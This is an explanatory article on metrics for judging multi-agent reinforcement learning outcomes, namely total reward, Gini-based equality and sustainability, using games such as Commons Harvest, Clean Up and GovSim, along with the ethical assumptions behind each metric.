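# Measuring the ethical outcomes of multi-agent learning: total reward, equality, sustainability and their limits

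## Learning agents that share a resource, and why scoring them is hard

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs that learn at the same time in one environment, where each program's reward depends partly on what the others do. Often the programs share a resource, such as a stock of fish or an orchard that needs tending. Once the learning is over, researchers usually judge whether the group turned out well by computing a few numbers from a record of what rewards each program received and when. They disagree about which numbers to use, partly over arithmetic and partly over ethics.

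### From one agent to a group

An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In reinforcement learning, at each time step the agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number (in most of the games below, 1 for each apple it picks). The agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, including reward that arrives much later. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. An episode is one complete run of the game, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

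During training, agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one, but it scored the agents on undiscounted returns. Agents trained this way learn to maximise a slightly different quantity from the one they are scored on. That quantity gives more weight to the present, which could matter when a resource takes time to recover.

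For a single agent, the return is a natural score. A policy that gets a higher return than another in the same game is better at whatever the designer chose to reward. The designer may have rewarded the wrong thing, but there is only one agent whose reward to count.

How to score a group of learning agents depends on how their rewards relate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, and that reward serves as the score. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so the total is uninformative and the only useful measure is who won. Mixed-motive games lie in between. Each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. A run of such a game produces a list of returns, one per agent, and there is no obvious way to rank these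 lists. If every agent does better in one run than in another, few people would hesitate to call that run better. But when some agents gain and others lose, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each gain and loss.

### Social dilemmas

Most of the games in this literature are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a precise definition for any number of agents. It divides policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compares their average returns. A game is a social dilemma if (1) returns are higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, (2) a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors who exploit it, and (3) defecting earns a higher return than cooperating when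 few others cooperate, when most others do, or both. The paper calls the first of these incentives to defect fear and the second greed.

In a game with space and time, cooperating is a course of behaviour that an agent has to learn rather than a single move, and nobody can write down in advance which policies count as cooperation. Hughes and colleagues therefore made some agents defectors by removing their ability to contribute, or made some agents cooperators by barring them from harvesting where little was left. They then measured what cooperators and defectors earned in groups with different mixes of the two.

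Social dilemmas come in two broad types. In one, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they helped. In the other, an individual must hold back from depleting a common-pool resource, even though they could gain by doing so. A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that is hard to keep people out of and that shrinks as each user takes from it.

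### Three games that recur

Commons Harvest is the standard common-pool game. Agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In the original version, by Perolat and colleagues, an empty spot with more than four apples within two squares regrows with probability 0.1 at each step, which takes 10 steps on average. With three or four apples nearby the probability is 0.05, and with one or two it is 0.01, which takes 100 steps on average. With none it is zero, so a patch that the agents have stripped stays bare until the game resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent also has a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the removed agent can't collect apples and the agent firing it spends time aiming.

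Hughes and colleagues kept the idea, slowed the regrowth and replaced the time-out with a fine that takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. Returns can therefore fall below zero, which was impossible in the original. Later variants alter the map. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), *Closed* puts the apples in rooms that a single agent can defend, and *Partnership* has rooms that take two agents to defend.

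Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, is the standard public-goods game. Apples grow in an orchard watered by a distant river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Every episode begins at that level, so no agent can earn anything until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so as long as others clean, each agent does best by staying in the orchard.

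Both games are still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) hides part of the rules, such as which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste, or at which stage of ripeness an apple gives the most reward. Language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have to work out these rules over five trials on the same map.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which the agents are language models. They learn only in a loose sense, because they are not trained on the game. Each model reads the rules, remembers earlier months and decides what to do. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses how much to catch, all the catches happen at once, and the agents then see one another's choices and talk. The remaining fish then double,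 up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture grazed by sheep and a river polluted by factories.

Suppose five agents share a full lake holding 100 tons of fish. If each catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, and the group can repeat this every month. If one agent instead catches 20 in the first month while the other four keep to 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. For the lake to refill, the group can then catch only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each. After two months the greedy agent has 26 tons and each of the others has 16. Each would have had 20 if all five had kept to 10 a month, so the greedy agent has gained 6 tons and the group has lost 10. If all five catch 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and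 each ends the run with 20 tons, compared with 120 if all had kept to 10 a month for twelve months.

### Three outcomes to compare

Suppose that four agents have finished an episode of some such game. Here are three ways it might have gone, with each agent's return.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
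| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A is clearly better than C, since every agent has more in A. Comparing A and B is harder. Three of the four agents do better in B, so B would win a vote, but the fourth goes from 20 to nothing.

Adding up the returns ranks B above A. The methods for mixed-motive games that Du and colleagues reviewed all give weight to this sum, the collective return, or to the average, which ranks groups of equal size in the same way. One argument for the sum is that a unit should count the same whoever receives it. Another is that dividing B's 120 units evenly would give everyone 30, which is more than anyone has in A, although that division might not happen.

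People who look first at the distribution will see the zero in B as the most important entry in the table and A as the best outcome. C is exactly as even as A, though, so a measure of evenness alone cannot separate the two. The lowest return (20 in A, 0 in B, 2 in C) does separate them, but it also ranks C above B.

The three lists don't show what state the orchard was in at the end. The agents in B may have stripped it early in the episode or left it full. On a third view, this matters more than anything in the table, because the end of an episode is an arbitrary place to stop counting, and a group that has stripped its orchard will earn nothing afterwards. The simplest measure of this in GovSim is survival time, the number of rounds for which the stock stays above its collapse level.

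Someone choosing between two systems may want one number that weighs these things against each other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five separate GovSim measures and a single weighted score. Another option is to multiply the returns rather than add them as the first view does. B then scores zero because one of its returns is zero. Either way, whoever picks the weights or the rule decides in advance how A and B compare.

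One can also report the measures separately instead of combining them. Perolat and colleagues reported four side by side because they argued that no single number can adequately track such a group, and Piatti and colleagues followed their approach. The reader then sees B's large total next to its poor equality and has to weigh the two, which often leaves two groups unranked.

The last view is that returns are the wrong thing to measure, or at least not the only thing. Agent 4 in B might have spent the episode cleaning the river while the others ate, been kept out of the orchard by the others' beams, or never learned to walk towards apples. The list of returns is the same in each case. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) hold in *SocialJax* that return alone does not fully capture behaviour, so they also count the river tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the apples left on the map in Commons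 Harvest. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a GovSim variant, shows the problem more clearly because its agents write and vote on laws that can penalise a large catch, move resources between members or remove a member. A lake may last because everyone ate less or because the group removed someone, and many people would judge those two groups differently.

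### What the numbers measure

Every score built on returns depends on rewards that a designer chose. In the original Clean Up, an apple is worth 1 and cleaning is worth nothing. In the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. The same moves would produce a lower total there, and the cleaners would look worse off, even though every agent ate just as many apples. The designer also decides who receives what. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues train some groups on individual rewards and others on a common reward that every agent receives. An equality score computed from the common reward is perfect no matter who picked the apples. In GovSim, the reward is the amount an agent collects, and *Theory of Scene* (2026), which runs the game without the conversation, explicitly tells each agent to maximise its long-run harvest. In their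 lecture slides in *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single reward number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

Calling these measures "ethical" is therefore an interpretation. Reading a logged return of 0 as deprivation assumes that returns stand for something that matters to somebody, such as the income of fishers whom the agents model or what the agents deliver to the people they act for. That assumption is easier to defend in some cases than in others, but the calculation is the same in every case. Du and colleagues note that the choice of metric depends on the principles being evaluated, and they found little consensus in the field on how to measure cooperativeness.

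## Total reward as the measure of a group

The collective return is the simplest of the measures, but researchers compute it in several ways, and these can rank the same two groups differently.

### The formula and its variants

Perolat and colleagues call the measure efficiency, or the utilitarian metric, and define it as

U = E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T]

where R₁ to R_N are the returns of the N agents and T is the number of time steps in the episode. The E stands for expected value. Apples regrow at random, so the same agents earn different amounts in different episodes, and U is the average over many of them. The accompanying text describes U as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps and not by the number of players. What it gives is the reward that the whole group earns per step.

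For the three outcomes in the previous section, the sums are 80 for A, 120 for B and 8 for C. The averages per agent are 20, 30 and 2. If the episode lasted 1,000 steps, U is 0.08, 0.12 and 0.008. B is highest and C lowest on all three measures. The ranking is always the same when the number of agents and the length of the episode are fixed, because each measure divides the same sum by a constant. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) defines the collective return as the average.

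The versions can rank groups differently when the groups differ in size. Four agents with 20 each have a total of 80, and eight agents with 15 each have a total of 120, so the larger group has the higher sum but the lower average. Philosophers debate the same choice as total versus average utilitarianism. Episode length can also change the ranking. A group that earns 60 in 500 steps has a higher U than a group that earns 80 in 1,000 steps, but a lower sum.

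A third version divides the total by the most that the group could have earned. In the fishing game described earlier, the five agents earn 600 tons between them if each catches 10 a month, and 100 tons if they empty the lake at once. The maximum is 650 tons, which they earn by catching 50 a month for eleven months and then emptying the lake of its 100 tons in the twelfth, when the run ends and there are no later catches to lose. Whoever computes the share has to decide whether to include that last haul in the benchmark. In a grid game such as Commons Harvest, nobody knows the maximum, so researchers use the best score that any trained agents have reached.

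Dividing total reward by a maximum doesn't change rankings within one game, but it matters when averaging over several games, because the game with the largest numbers otherwise dominates the average. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues report a return of 970 for one training method in Clean Up and 164 for the same method in Coins, a two-player game. Without this division, a 10% improvement in Clean Up would raise the average more than a 50% improvement in Coins.

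### Why researchers add returns up

Total reward stays the same when two agents swap returns, so it does not favour one agent over another. It also rises whenever one agent gains and no other loses, which is not true of some alternatives. The lowest return does not change when only better-off agents gain, and an equality score falls when the richest agent alone gains. Anyone who gives a group a lower score because one agent gained at nobody's expense should explain who was harmed.

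In a social dilemma, the difference between the total under full cooperation and the total under full defection measures how much the group loses through selfishness. Guo and colleagues trained groups on individual rewards and on common rewards, which gives an estimate of this gap. In Clean Up, returns were 0 with individual rewards and 970 with common rewards. On the open map of Commons Harvest, they were 67 and 420. The gap was smaller in Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, with returns of 446 and 726.

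These gaps are probably underestimates, because training on the group's reward doesn't always produce the highest total. In Clean Up, with seven agents, Guo and colleagues got a return of 1,780 (with a standard deviation of 340 between runs) when each agent kept a quarter of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other six. They argue that an agent that receives everybody's reward struggles to tell which of its actions helped, and can also benefit from the others' work without contributing. So researchers can judge a group by its total reward without training the agents on it.

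Total reward can also expose failures that a measure of conduct misses. Guo and colleagues, for example, counted the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. One of their training methods has an "altruistic" setting, which penalises an agent when its own reward is large relative to the others'. On the open map, agents trained this way left about 38 apples, against about 24 for agents trained on the group's reward, so by this measure they look more cooperative. But they earned only about 255, against 420, because they left apples for one another that nobody then ate. Guo and colleagues note that in extreme cases such agents may collect nothing.

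### Schelling diagrams

Comparing a group's total reward under full cooperation and full defection shows how much the group stands to lose, but not why its members would defect. To show why, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who used such diagrams in a 1973 article. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents who cooperate. One line shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and a second line shows what it earns by defecting.

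In one example, four agents each start with 10 units and can either keep them or put them in a pot. Each contribution of 10 grows to 16, and all four agents share the pot equally, whether or not they contributed.

| Other agents who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from cooperating | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Return from defecting | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

Defecting earns an agent 6 more than cooperating in every column, however many others cooperate, so the game has both fear and greed, the two incentives to defect defined earlier. Yet the total is only 40 if all four defect (10 each), compared with 64 if all four cooperate (16 each). Each agent that switches to cooperating loses 6 but gives each of the other three 4, which raises the total by 6.

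Nobody can fill in this table by arithmetic when agents have to learn the game, so Guo and colleagues ran experiments. They used agents trained on the group's reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors, put different numbers of each into the same game, and averaged the returns over 30 episodes.

All three Commons Harvest maps had the incentive structure called fear, in which an agent does best by cooperating if everyone else does, but does better by defecting once some of the others defect. On the open map, a single defector was enough to hurt everyone badly, because it took the last apple in a patch, which ended regrowth there. The cooperators had learned to leave plenty of apples on each patch, so they also tended to hold back while the defector ate. On the map with separate rooms, severe damage required more than one defector, since a lone defector still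 had to find its way into the other room after stripping the first.

Clean Up involved greed instead. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river, and once enough of them do, the others earn more by staying in the orchard.

A Schelling diagram also contains information that the total leaves out. If exactly one of the four agents in the table cooperates, the total is 46, which is higher than if none do. But the cooperator gets 4 and the others get 14 each, so the agent that raised the total is worse off than if all four had defected. The diagram's lines depend, however, on which trained agents represent cooperators. If training on the group's reward produced unskilled cooperators, the diagram will make cooperation look less worthwhile than it could be.

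### Scoring agents among strangers

Agents that train together can earn a high total reward by adapting to one another's habits, but may do badly with unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the Melting Pot benchmark, which tests for this, with over 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. In each scenario, the agents under test (the focal agents) play alongside background agents they have not encountered before. The score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal agents alone. Agapiou and colleagues chose it over the total partly because the suite includes zero-sum games, where the total is always zero.

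This can reverse a ranking. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game in the original benchmark, agents plant and eat berries that ripen faster when more of the field is one colour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives results for the OPRE algorithm, trained on either each agent's own reward or the group's average reward.

| Who the agents play with | Trained on own reward | Trained on group's average |
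|---|---|---|
| Each other | 61.4 | 92.4 |
| Strangers, first scenario | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| Strangers, second scenario | 140.3 | 39.1 |

When grouped with each other, the agents trained on the group's average reward earned about 50% more than the others. With strangers, they still earned more in the first scenario, but less than a third as much as the others in the second. Measuring total reward only among familiar partners would not have shown this reversal.

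The focal score, too, is incomplete, because it does not measure what happens to the background agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in our three outcomes are focal and agents 3 and 4 are background. The focal average is 20 in A and 45 in B, so B looks more than twice as good, but the background average falls from 20 to 15. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background agents' average return and how unequal their returns are. They say the effect on the background agents may indicate how the trained agents would affect people.

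### The false solution in Harvest

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents and gave some of them an extra reward for changing what the others do. They judged the method by the collective return in Clean Up and Harvest (also called Commons Harvest). They reasoned that, because of how these games are built, a group with a higher total must have learned to cooperate better.

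A high total reward doesn't always mean that every agent has learned well. In some runs of Harvest, one agent fails to learn and never collects an apple. The total in these runs is very high because, with one fewer agent eating from the orchard, the others can harvest sustainably without much restraint.

The fishing game shows how large this effect could be. Suppose only some of the five agents ever learn to fish, and each of those tries to catch 20 tons a month. When the lake holds less than they want, they share whatever is left.

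| Agents that fish | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months with a catch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Total catch (tons) | 100 | 120 | 160 | 480 | 240 |

The fishers are equally greedy in every column. When only two of them fish, the 60 tons they leave each month are enough to refill the lake. The group of five then earns almost five times as much as when everybody fishes, although three of its members get nothing.

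Jaques and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding every Harvest run in which an agent had failed to learn to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them. They also reported the total multiplied by an equality score. Discarding the runs was reasonable, and it probably lowered the totals they reported, since those runs had inflated scores. For example, if five runs had totals of 700, 720, 740, 1,100 and 1,100, and the last two contained an agent that never learned, the average would be 872 with those two runs and 720 without them.

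But if runs are discarded, the reported number is the average total only for runs in which every agent learned to eat, and it no longer reflects how often that happens. A method that fails to teach one agent to eat in four runs out of ten can look as good as one that never fails. Discarding runs also makes comparisons noisier, because Jaques and colleagues ran each setting with only five random seeds. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary too, since it keeps a run in which one agent picks three apples but drops a run in which it picks none. Readers can correct for some of this if they know how many runs of each method the researchers dropped.

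In Clean Up, Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted share of everyone else's. These agents earned higher totals, but every solution that scored above 20 points left at least one agent with no more than zero. The same rule of discarding runs in which some agent earned nothing would therefore have removed all the successful ones. Kim and Sycara found a similar division of labour when they trained four agents in Clean Up on the average return. One agent monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. In a 2026 experiment, the most productive group again left one agent with nothing. An agent with a return of zero may be doing the group's most useful work in Clean Up but may have failed to learn in Harvest. The total doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who discard one and keep the other are applying a standard that total reward doesn't include.

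A group can also get this kind of boost without a failed learner. Perolat and colleagues tracked U over the course of training. At the start, when the agents moved at random, U was already close to the highest value it would reach, because clumsy agents leave most of the apples alone. As the agents learned to harvest efficiently, they depleted the apples, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as they had at random. U then recovered and slightly passed its original level, but mainly because the agents had learned to knock one another out of play with the time-out beam, which left fewer of them eating at any moment. Comparing only the first and last values of U would therefore show almost no difference between a group of peaceful beginners and a group in constant conflict.

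### Whether one agent's reward can be added to another's

So far we have assumed that a unit of reward is worth the same whichever agent receives it. Suppose a programmer doubles every reward that agent 4 receives. This doesn't change which policy earns agent 4 the most, so in principle its behavior need not change, although in practice a neural network may learn faster or slower on the new scale. If the agents play exactly the same episodes as before, the total for A rises from 80 to 100, and the total for B stays at 120 because agent 4 earned nothing there. If the programmer multiplies agent 4's rewards by four instead, the total for A is 140, which is higher than B's, even though every apple went to the same agent as before.

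Adding a constant to agent 4's return in both runs would not change their ranking, since both totals would rise by the same amount. Ranking runs by total reward therefore requires the agents' returns to have the same unit, but not the same zero point.

Economists have argued about this problem for people. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), held that no observation can establish whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. People's choices only show how each of them ranks the options. On his view, anyone who adds up satisfactions is making an ethical assumption. The assumption may be a good one, he thought, but economists shouldn't present it as a finding.

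John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding up individual utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by their expected utility, that society's ranking works the same way, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

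To see why other rules fail, suppose two agents can either have 5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each agent expects 5 either way, so both are indifferent if they care only about return. Someone who ranks outcomes by the lowest return prefers the certain option, because the lowest return is 5 without the coin and 0 with it. They could apply their rule to the expected returns instead, but then society would no longer be ranking prospects by expected utility. Critics can fairly reject one of the assumptions because they care about how things turn out as well as what each agent could expect beforehand.

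Learning agents fit the first assumption unusually well, since their designers build them to maximise an expected sum of rewards. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and doubling agent 4's reward scale has the same effect as doubling its weight. To get equal weights, Harsanyi asked which society somebody would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A person in that position would expect 30 in B and 20 in A. This still requires comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi replied to sceptics like Robbins that when two people have the same preferences and react in the same way, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much satisfaction they get.

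This answer arguably suits learning agents better than people. In the original Commons Harvest, all the agents run the same learning algorithm, have the same available actions, and receive a reward of 1 for each apple. Swapping two agents would change only their labels, so there is no basis for weighting one agent's reward above the other's. The rescaling objection would matter if the agents' rewards were on different scales, but in this game they all use the same scale.

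Adding up the agents' rewards requires them to share a reward rule, but not to have equal opportunities. Kim and Sycara use a version of Coins with a green agent and a red agent. Each agent gets 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 when a coin of its own colour is taken by the other, but 15 out of every 16 coins are green. The two agents' rewards are still in the same units, but the green agent has far more to gain by collecting its own colour, which is a reason to look at the distribution of rewards as well.

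The reply fails when agents have different roles with different rewards. The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only symmetric games, but Agapiou and colleagues added roles, which can give players different observations and actions. One of their games has predators and prey. The average reward across both kinds of agent depends on how much reward the designers chose to give predators for a catch and prey for food.

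Identical agents can also act for people in different situations. Suppose two copies of one language model fish for two households, one hungry and one with more than it can eat. Adding their catches in tons shows how much fish the group landed. But a ton does more good in the hungry household, so the total is a poor guide to how well off the two households are, even though the same model fishes for both.

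## Equality of payoffs and the Gini coefficient

Outcome B would still have a total of 120 if agent 1 had taken all of it. To tell such cases apart, researchers often report an equality score alongside the total. This score is usually based on the Gini coefficient, which the statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912 and which economists mostly apply to incomes.

### Computing the score

In B the returns are 50, 40, 30 and 0, so the six pairs of agents have gaps of 10, 20, 50, 10, 40 and 30, which add up to 160. The Gini coefficient is calculated by counting each pair twice and including each agent's gap of zero with itself. That makes 16 gaps that sum to 320, or 20 on average. Dividing by twice the mean return (2 × 30 = 60) gives a Gini coefficient of 1/3. The equality score is one minus the coefficient, which is 2/3.

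Perolat and colleagues write the same calculation in one line:

equality score = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N))

For B this is 1 − 320 / (2 × 4 × 120), which is again 2/3. All the gaps in A and C are zero, so both score 1.

### The case for looking at the distribution

Total reward can be high even when one agent takes almost all of it. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues trained four agents that had to share a single server. Agents that learned independently kept the server busy 99% of the time, averaged over 100 runs, but the most successful agent had it for about 90% of the time and the least successful never got it.

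Egalitarians think inequality matters even if it has no other bad effects. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can give a large benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to another child who is worse off. Utilitarians consider only the size of the benefits, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the worse-off child. Anyone who agrees with him needs to know who is worse off, and by how much, before judging an outcome.

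The distribution of payoffs can also show how a group works. In an experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one of twelve agents could fire the time-out beam. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and collected more apples than they did, although it foraged in a smaller area. Across several maps, the researchers found more inequality where agents could shut one another out of part of the orchard.

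The Gini coefficient can be a useful warning even for someone who cares only about total reward. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Clean Up. When every agent maximised the group's total reward, only two learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing. The group ate about 40 apples per episode, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. If the other five agents got no apples, an even split between the two harvesters would have given a coefficient of 5/7, or about 0.71, and a value of 0.8 means that one of them took roughly four fifths of the apples.

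Xu and colleagues then trained a group on a different objective, the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, which gives more weight to gains for agents that have little. This group ate about 120 apples and shared them far more evenly. Xu and colleagues attribute the earlier group's low total to a problem that Guo and colleagues also saw when training on a common reward: agents couldn't tell which of their own actions had helped. If they are right, this problem caused both the low total and the inequality, so greater equality may not have been what made the second group more productive.

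### Names, units and transfers

Like the total, the equality score stays the same when two agents swap returns, but it also doesn't depend on the units of reward. If every apple were worth 10 instead of 1, the total and the gaps between agents' returns would all be ten times as large, so the score would stay the same. This makes it easier to compare equality across games with different reward scales.

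The score also rises whenever a richer agent gives something to a poorer one and still has at least as much as the receiver afterwards. Economists call this requirement the Pigou-Dalton principle, after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. If agent 1 in B gives 10 to agent 4, the returns become 40, 40, 30 and 10. The six gaps then sum to 100 instead of 160, and the score rises from 0.67 to 0.79. If agent 1 gave all 50 to agent 4, the two would change places and the score would stay at 0.67. Some simple measures, such as the gap between the richest and the poorest agent, don't satisfy the principle. That gap stays the same when the agent with 40 in B gives 5 to the agent with 30.

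The equality score is independent of units only if every agent's rewards are multiplied by the same factor. Doubling only agent 1's rewards in A gives returns of 40, 20, 20 and 20 and a score of 0.85, although every agent still eats the same number of apples. The score also depends on where zero is. If each agent in B received an extra 100 for taking part, the gaps would stay the same but the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.92. Total reward needs only a common unit, but the equality score also needs a meaningful zero, such as having eaten no apples.

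### Other measures of inequality

Other measures share these properties with the Gini coefficient but can rank two outcomes differently by equality. A fourth outcome, D, has returns of 70, 16.7, 16.7 and 16.7, for a total of 120, the same as B's. In B one agent is left out, while in D one agent is far ahead and the others are level.

| Measure | B (50, 40, 30, 0) | D (70, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7) | More equal outcome |
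|---|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.62 | 0.77 | B |
| Jain's index | 0.72 | 0.63 | B |
| Atkinson index | 0.26 | 0.11 | D |

The gaps in D sum to 160, exactly as in B, so the equality score is the same for both.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean, and a lower value means more equality. Because the standard deviation squares each agent's distance from the mean, a single agent far from the mean counts heavily. Agent 1 in D is 40 above the mean of 30, while no agent in B is more than 30 away from it.

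Jain's index, which computer scientists devised to measure how fairly a network shares its capacity, is the square of the agents' total return divided by the product of the number of agents and the sum of their squared returns. A higher value means more equality. The index equals 1 / (1 + V²), where V is the coefficient of variation, so both measures give the same ranking of outcomes from most to least equal.

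The Atkinson index gives more weight to the lowest returns. A parameter sets how much more. The table uses a value of one half, which makes the index one minus (the sum of the square roots of the returns)² / (N² × the mean). A lower index means more equality. Square roots rise steeply near zero and then flatten, so an agent whose return goes from 0 to 5 changes the index much more than one whose return goes from 40 to 45.

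This strongly affects how the index responds to transfers. Suppose that in B the agent with 50 gives 5 to the agent with 40. The Atkinson index barely moves, from 0.258 to 0.256. If the agent with 30 instead gives 5 to the agent with nothing, the index falls to 0.113. The equality score rises to 0.69 in both cases, because its response to a transfer depends on how many places apart the two agents are in the ranking, and in both cases they are neighbours. The Atkinson index is probably the better choice if the main worry is an agent being left with nothing, while the coefficient of variation is better if the main worry is one agent pulling away from the rest.

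Nguyen and colleagues argue that groups with nearly the same value on any of these indices may have many agents slightly off the mean or a few very far off, and that groups with a few extreme agents need more correction. They propose ignoring differences within a chosen tolerance of the mean, recording how far outside it each agent lies, and computing how much of this excess would have to move between agents for all of them to have the same amount.

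With a tolerance of 20%, the measure is 17 for B and 20 for D, so it separates them. Its flaw is that it treats distance above and below the mean in the same way. In a group with returns of 45, 45, 15 and 15, all four agents are 15 from the mean, so they have equal excess and the measure takes its best value, 0, although two agents have three times as much as the others. If a richer agent gives 5 to a poorer one, the measure worsens to 5. Nguyen and colleagues claim that their measure satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, but in this example it doesn't. They suggest splitting it into one part for agents above the mean and one for those below, which would at least expose the problem here.

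### Equal because everyone has little

C scores as well as A on every index in the table, although each agent in A has ten times the payoff. Trained agents can also score well on equality while performing poorly. In the server experiment, one training method kept the server busy only 35% of the time but had a coefficient of variation of 0.22, against 1.56 for the independent learners. Agents that acted at random used the server 16% of the time and looked almost as fair, with a coefficient of 0.26.

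Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found something similar with two agents in Harvest. Agents trained only on their own reward had an equality score of 0.99 and together earned 0.49 per step. Agents trained to care about each other's returns and how equal those returns were had a slightly lower score, 0.96, but together earned 0.72. The selfish agents had stripped the orchard and shared the little it produced almost equally. The difference between 0.99 and 0.96 is too small to mean much, especially as Wei and colleagues used one random seed for each method, but the equality score clearly did not reflect the large difference in what the agents earned.

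Xu and colleagues make the same point about Clean Up, where they say selfish agents can end up with more equal rewards merely because they all compete for the same apples, possibly at the group's expense. When all agents have the same abilities and access to the resource, a high equality score is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to share.

### What counts as the worst score

With the formula above, the equality score when one agent has everything is 1/N, not 0. That is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and 0.08 for twelve. A score of 0.25 is therefore the worst possible result for a group of four, but in a group of twelve it could mean that three agents share everything equally. Xu and colleagues give the range of the Gini coefficient as 0 to 1, as people often do, but with their formula and seven agents it can't exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. Their value of 0.8 was therefore closer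 to complete monopoly than the stated range suggests.

Wei and colleagues use a version that divides by 2(N − 1) times the total instead of 2N. They read a score of 0 as one agent taking all the rewards, which is correct for their version for any group size. The same outcome can therefore have quite different scores in different papers. B has a score of 0.67 with the 2N formula and 0.56 with Wei and colleagues' version. The difference is greatest in the smallest groups. One pair of agents in Wei and colleagues' experiments has an average score of 0.06, which would be 0.53 with the 2N formula that Perolat and colleagues use.

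Which version is better depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In a pair of agents with 20 and 0, and in a group of four with 20, 20, 0 and 0, half the agents have everything. The formula with 2N gives both groups 0.5, which seems right if what matters is the share of agents who go without. The formula with 2(N − 1) gives 0 for the pair and 0.33 for the group of four, which seems right for measuring how close a group is to one agent having everything. Researchers who compare groups of different sizes should say which formula they used.

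### Penalties and zeros

The equality score is not meaningful when returns can be negative. If two agents have returns of 10 and −8, their total is 2 and the gap between them is 18, which the Gini formula counts twice. The Gini coefficient is therefore 36 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 4.5, and the equality score is −3.5. If the returns are 8 and −10, the total is −2 and the equality score is 5.5, well above the score of 1 for perfect equality.

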